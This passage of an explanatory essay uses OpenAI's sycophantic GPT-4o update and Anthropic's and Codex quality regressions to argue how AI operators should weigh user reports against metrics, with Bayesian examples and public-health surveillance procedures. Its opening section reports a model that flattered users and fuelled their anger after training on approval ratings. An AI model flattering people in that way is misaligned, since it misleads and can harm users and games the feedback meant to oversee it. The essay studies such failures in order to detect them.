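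OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of problems that users noticed and the companies' own measurements missed.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 (Dai and colleagues date it a few days earlier). The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

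OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. So did an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI reviewed their ratings, preferences and usage. But experienced staff also talk to each new model before release, and some felt that this one was slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but OpenAI had no release test for it.

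OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had good figures but made its testers uneasy. It released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching feedback and other data, the company could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

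The good ratings were poor evidence because OpenAI had used the same kind of rating to train the update. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings can make a model more flattering, which can then improve its results in an A/B test that counts them. This is another example of Goodhart's law. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

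OpenAI then promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also said it would add tests for flattery to its release checks, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be slight, so users found it harder to connect what they noticed with a new version.

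### Anthropic's three faults

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's choices.

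The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of those requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

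Anthropic's tests missed the problems users were describing. McAllister explains that the tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging also made the routing fault hard to detect. If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a good answer, a fault in 0.8 per cent of requests would lower the overall success rate by only 0.16 points. But once a user's request went to the wrong server, their next requests were likely to go there too, so some people got repeated bad answers. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

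The reports were hard to interpret too. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routine change because they had no clear way to compare online reports with recent changes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Even so, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to find and isolate the faults.

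Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, which would run continuously on the servers that customers actually use, and better tools for investigating users' reports.

### The same disagreement in 2026

A similar disagreement arose the next spring, again over Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes:

- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced how long the tool thinks by default, because some users had complained of long waits. Others soon reported that it seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
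- On 26 March, an update introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. Users found it forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between steps, which made its code worse. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the second fault from staff. The word limit had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3 per cent drop in performance on one test.

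Anthropic's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Some users said they felt "gaslit" and had cancelled their subscriptions. The company rejects the charge that it was not open about the problems.

The users were right that the tool had got worse, but they may have been wrong about why. Many suspected Anthropic of rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledges that demand had strained its capacity but denies ever degrading its models on purpose. It traced the complaints to specific mistakes.

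### Complaints that mostly did not check out

Documented cases in which such complaints were unfounded are harder to find. The closest one is from late 2025, when a growing number of users said that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had got worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September. Neither the main product figures nor OpenAI's own use of the tool supported the complaints, but the company had some of its best engineers investigate full-time for a week.

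In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the Codex team found no large fault that could explain a steady decline. The team checked possible causes one at a time. Recent changes to the model's instructions had done no harm, and neither had web search. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. They also confirmed a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

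Some of the complaints were accurate even though Codex had no major fault. Users said tasks were taking longer, while OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. In some reported sessions, the model was repeatedly retrying a task and waiting longer each time, which can easily go unnoticed in an average response time. More sessions had also become so long that Codex had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, which lowers its performance each time. People could therefore get worse results without any change to the model.

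The investigation also missed a fault that a user, John Zachary Fitch, identified in January 2026. Codex was deleting settings that some programs need to find their software libraries, so these programs switched to much slower methods without displaying an error. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a calculation that took 2.7 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. Fitch's account is partly self-promotion, but OpenAI fixed the fault the day after Fitch reported it and thanked Fitch in its release notes. The fault first reached users on 1 October, so it existed during the investigation but cannot explain the complaints from September.

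### How much should a normal dashboard reassure?

A dashboard that shows no problem, or an investigation that finds none, is evidence of safety only if it would have detected this kind of harm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much this matters.

Suppose a certain kind of harm occurs in 5 per cent of months, or 50 in every 1,000. A cluster of similar reports appears in 60 per cent of the months with harm and 6 per cent of those without, so a cluster is ten times as likely when there is harm. Over 1,000 months, clusters will appear in 30 months with harm and 57 without. An operator who knows only that there is a cluster should put the probability of harm at 30 in 87, or about 34 per cent.

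Suppose the dashboard is quiet. If it catches 10 per cent of such harms and raises false alarms 5 per cent of the time, it will be quiet in 27 of the 30 harmful months and about 54 of the 57 harmless ones. The probability of harm is then 27 in 81, or 33 per cent, so the quiet dashboard has made almost no difference. If it catches 90 per cent of such harms, it will be quiet in only 3 of the harmful months and the same 54 harmless ones. The probability of harm is then 3 in 57, or about 5 per cent, so the quiet dashboard has almost cancelled out the evidence from the reports.

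It is quicker to calculate this with odds. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19, and the rule is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the reports if there is harm ÷ chance if there isn't) × (chance of a quiet dashboard if there is harm ÷ chance if there isn't)

With the weak dashboard, the odds are 1/19 × 10 × 0.90/0.95 = 0.50, a probability of 33 per cent. With the strong one, the odds are 1/19 × 10 × 0.10/0.95 = 0.055, a probability of 5 per cent.

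Good figures can even justify more concern. Suppose 90 per cent of flattering updates do well in an A/B test, but only 60 per cent of other updates do. A good result is 1.5 times as likely if the update is flattering, so it raises the probability of harm from 34 to 44 per cent.

An operator can estimate how sensitive its dashboard is by listing past harms of the same kind and counting how many the dashboard detected. The operator can also plant errors in a test copy of the system and check whether any indicator moves. For example, the clinic with the AI scribe could replace decreasing steroid doses with fixed ones in 50 old notes. If doctors missed the errors, the share of drafts they sign unchanged would probably stay the same.

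The factor of ten for the reports is harder to estimate, because their accuracy depends heavily on what people can observe. If the factor is three instead of ten, the probability with the weak dashboard is 13 per cent, still more than twice what it was before the reports.

### The independence assumption

Multiplying the two factors assumes that the reports and the dashboard are independent once we know whether there is harm. In months with harm, the dashboard must be equally likely to react whether or not people send reports, and the same must hold in months without harm.

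A dashboard's detection rate for harms that users report often differs somewhat from its rate for all harms. Large faults are easier for both users and the dashboard to detect, so the dashboard may catch 15 per cent of the harms that produce clusters of reports, even if it catches only 10 per cent of all harms. This barely changes the probability after a quiet month, which would be 32 per cent instead of 33. A dashboard may instead be good at finding small statistical biases that nobody notices and poor at finding wrong doses that nurses notice at once. A quiet month is then weaker evidence against a reported harm than the dashboard's overall record suggests.

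An operator should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a dashboard tracks the number of complaints, an alarm triggered by that number does not confirm the complaints. Similarly, 20 people repeating one popular post should not be counted as 20 separate observations.

### When is it worth acting?

The operator does not have to be sure that harm is real before doing something about it. It should act when:

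probability of harm × loss that acting would avoid > cost of acting

Suppose the avoidable loss is 20, in any unit that can measure both harm and money. An investigation that costs 1 is worthwhile if the probability is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. Pausing the system costs 8, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 8 ÷ 20, or 40 per cent.

| What the dashboard is like | Probability after reports and good figures | Investigate? | Pause? |
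|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 10% of such harms | 33% | Yes | Not yet |
| Catches 50% | 22% | Yes | No |
| Catches 90% | 5% | Barely worth it | No |
| Looks better when there is harm, as with flattery | 44% | Yes | Yes |

With the weak dashboard, the operator should investigate at once but keep the system running, then use the result to decide whether to pause it. Suppose the investigation would find a harm 90 per cent of the time when there is one and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. A positive result would then raise the probability of harm from 33 to 90 per cent, and a negative result would lower it to 5 per cent.

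An investigation prevents harm only if it finds the problem and somebody fixes it. If that happens half the time, the threshold for investigating doubles to 10 per cent, still well below 33 per cent. Quick precautions may also be worthwhile before the investigation ends. The clinic could ask doctors that day to check every changing dose, which takes a few seconds per note.

The avoidable loss has to include harm to the people affected. Otherwise the operator will wait too long to pause the system, because it pays for the pause while others suffer the harm. But a pause can also hurt people if the system prevents errors that staff would otherwise make. This is one reason to switch off only the faulty feature, where possible, instead of the whole system.

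OpenAI faced the decision in April 2025 before release, when waiting usually has the fewest drawbacks. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. The drawbacks of a few more days of testing would probably have been small compared with the possible harm to even a small share of those users, so the testers' unease justified a delay even if they were unlikely to be right.

### How public health combines figures and reports

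Public health agencies regularly have to act on both routine figures and scattered reports. The World Health Organization's guide *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014) distinguishes indicator-based surveillance from event-based surveillance. The first collects structured data that formal sources supply regularly, such as weekly counts of measles cases. The second collects mainly unstructured information, such as a rumour that several people in a village have died.

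Agencies need both reports and indicators because indicators can lag. Resolve to Save Lives' *How event-based surveillance is saving lives across Africa* explains that a case enters the figures only after a sick person seeks care, a health worker recognises the symptoms and a laboratory confirms the disease, a process that can take weeks.

*Evaluating event-based surveillance capacity in Africa* lists five steps for handling reports: detection, triage, verification, risk assessment, and an alert that leads to a response. Officials call unverified information a "signal", even if it is a single rumour, and call it an "event" once it has been verified.

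The first checks are simple and fast. In Afghanistan, a supervisor has 24 hours to triage and verify a community report, according to *Strengthening event-based surveillance (EBS)*. To triage it, the supervisor checks whether it could concern a genuine public health event and whether somebody has already reported the event. To verify it, the supervisor checks whether the report is true, whether the source is trustworthy and whether it meets set criteria.

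More senior staff handle the later steps. In a Vietnamese pilot project, village health workers reported to a local health station, which screened out irrelevant information. The district then checked whether the event had happened, and the province's risk assessment determined the response (*Developing monitoring and evaluation tools for event-based surveillance*). At Germany's national public health institute, the officer on duty presents verified reports at a daily team meeting, where the team makes the final decision (*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*).

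### Adapting the procedure to an AI system

The clinic could follow the same steps when the nurse reports three notes with the wrong steroid dose.

For triage, somebody reads every new report within a day and asks whether it could describe a real harm involving the scribe, and whether there have been others like it. The clinic should keep duplicate reports, which public health offices screen out, and link them to look for a pattern. The person doing triage should not close a report because the dashboard looks normal.

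An operator can verify what happened before looking for the cause. The clinic compares the three notes with the recordings. If the doctors clearly dictated decreasing doses, the scribe made the errors. German officers verify reports against official sources, but an AI operator's official source is often the dashboard, so the operator needs to check the original records instead. To judge whether a source is trustworthy, the operator should ask how the person knows.

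Staff who try to reproduce a fault should use the same version and settings as the person who reported it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI drew this lesson and moved more of their staff onto the version customers use. Even with a matching setup, failing to reproduce the fault is weak evidence against the report when the fault is intermittent or depends on unusual conditions.

The dashboard becomes useful when the clinic assesses the risk. If the dashboard shows no problem, the clinic gives that result more weight the more likely the dashboard was to detect the reported error. The clinic also considers how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect and whether it can be undone. Checking a random sample of notes about dose changes would show how common the error is. A small group should decide what to do, including someone who runs the system and someone who uses it on the ward.

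The response can start small and grow. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions within hours and restored the old model the next day. The clinic could warn its doctors immediately, then have them manually enter any dose that changes until the vendor fixes the scribe.

The public health procedure ends with the response, but an AI operator should add two more steps. The first is to create an indicator for the harm it has just confirmed, as OpenAI did for flattery and Anthropic did for stray foreign characters. Each month, the clinic could check 20 notes about dose changes and display the share that match the prescription. The second step is to plant a few errors and check that the indicator changes.

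The last step is to answer the people who reported the problem. The clinic should tell the nurse what it found, what it changed and whom to call if the error comes back. Even if the investigation finds nothing, people deserve an answer that explains what staff checked. Tibo did this well by listing the faults OpenAI had found and the suspected causes it had ruled out, and by asking users to keep reporting.

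### Objections to relying on reports

An operator who acts on reports may favor groups that complain loudly. The users who got Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate were largely programmers, who know how to describe a fault and where to post about it. Responding to one group can also harm another. Anthropic made Claude Code think less partly because some users had complained about waiting, and other users then got worse answers.

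An operator can reduce this problem by using the number of complaints to decide what to check first, but not what to change. Similarly, the German institute will examine a disease report just because the German media are very interested in it, but the team still decides whether the report matters to public health. This approach does not help people who never report, and dashboards can neglect small groups too, so an operator also needs random checks and direct contact with groups it rarely hears from.

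Operators may also worry that they will receive more reports than they can handle. Public health agencies handle far more information than most AI operators would receive, and they filter out nearly all of it. WHO's *Health Emergency Information and Risk Assessment* (2018) describes a typical month in which 500,000 pieces of information yield 5,000 signals for staff to screen, 300 events to investigate and 10 full risk assessments.

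National agencies have fewer items to review. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* reports that the country's disease control agency collected 99,945 items in five months of 2023. Of these, 2,844 met its selection criteria and 425 turned out to be potential threats to the country. That is about 650 items a day, of which 19 needed verification and three were potential threats. The work is manageable at that rate, but the figures don't show how many real threats the filters discarded.

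For AI companies the work can still be expensive. OpenAI's Codex team built software to sort more than 100 reports a day, and later set up a permanent team. A small vendor could not afford that, but it would also have fewer users.

A third objection is that institutions and courts give more weight to numbers than to reports, so an organisation that acts on reports may struggle to defend its decision. OpenAI's managers acted on good test results despite their own experts' unease. The British Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters based on Horizon's false figures.

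Numbers deserve some of this authority because other people can check them and they depend less on who reports them. Hindsight may also make the testers' hunch look more reliable than it was. OpenAI does not say how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about every other update, their unease would have been almost useless as a warning. A company can measure how reliable such doubts are by having testers record them before each release and later comparing them with what happened.

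Operators can also make reports more persuasive by turning them into numbers. The sequential test does this for a group's share of the reports, and a random sample of notes does it for the nurse's complaint. Where no good number exists, the organisation can agree in advance what a report will trigger. For example, the clinic could decide that two verified dose errors of the same kind within a month always trigger a check of 50 notes. A manager can then order the check under that rule, without having to defend a personal decision to trust a nurse over the dashboard.
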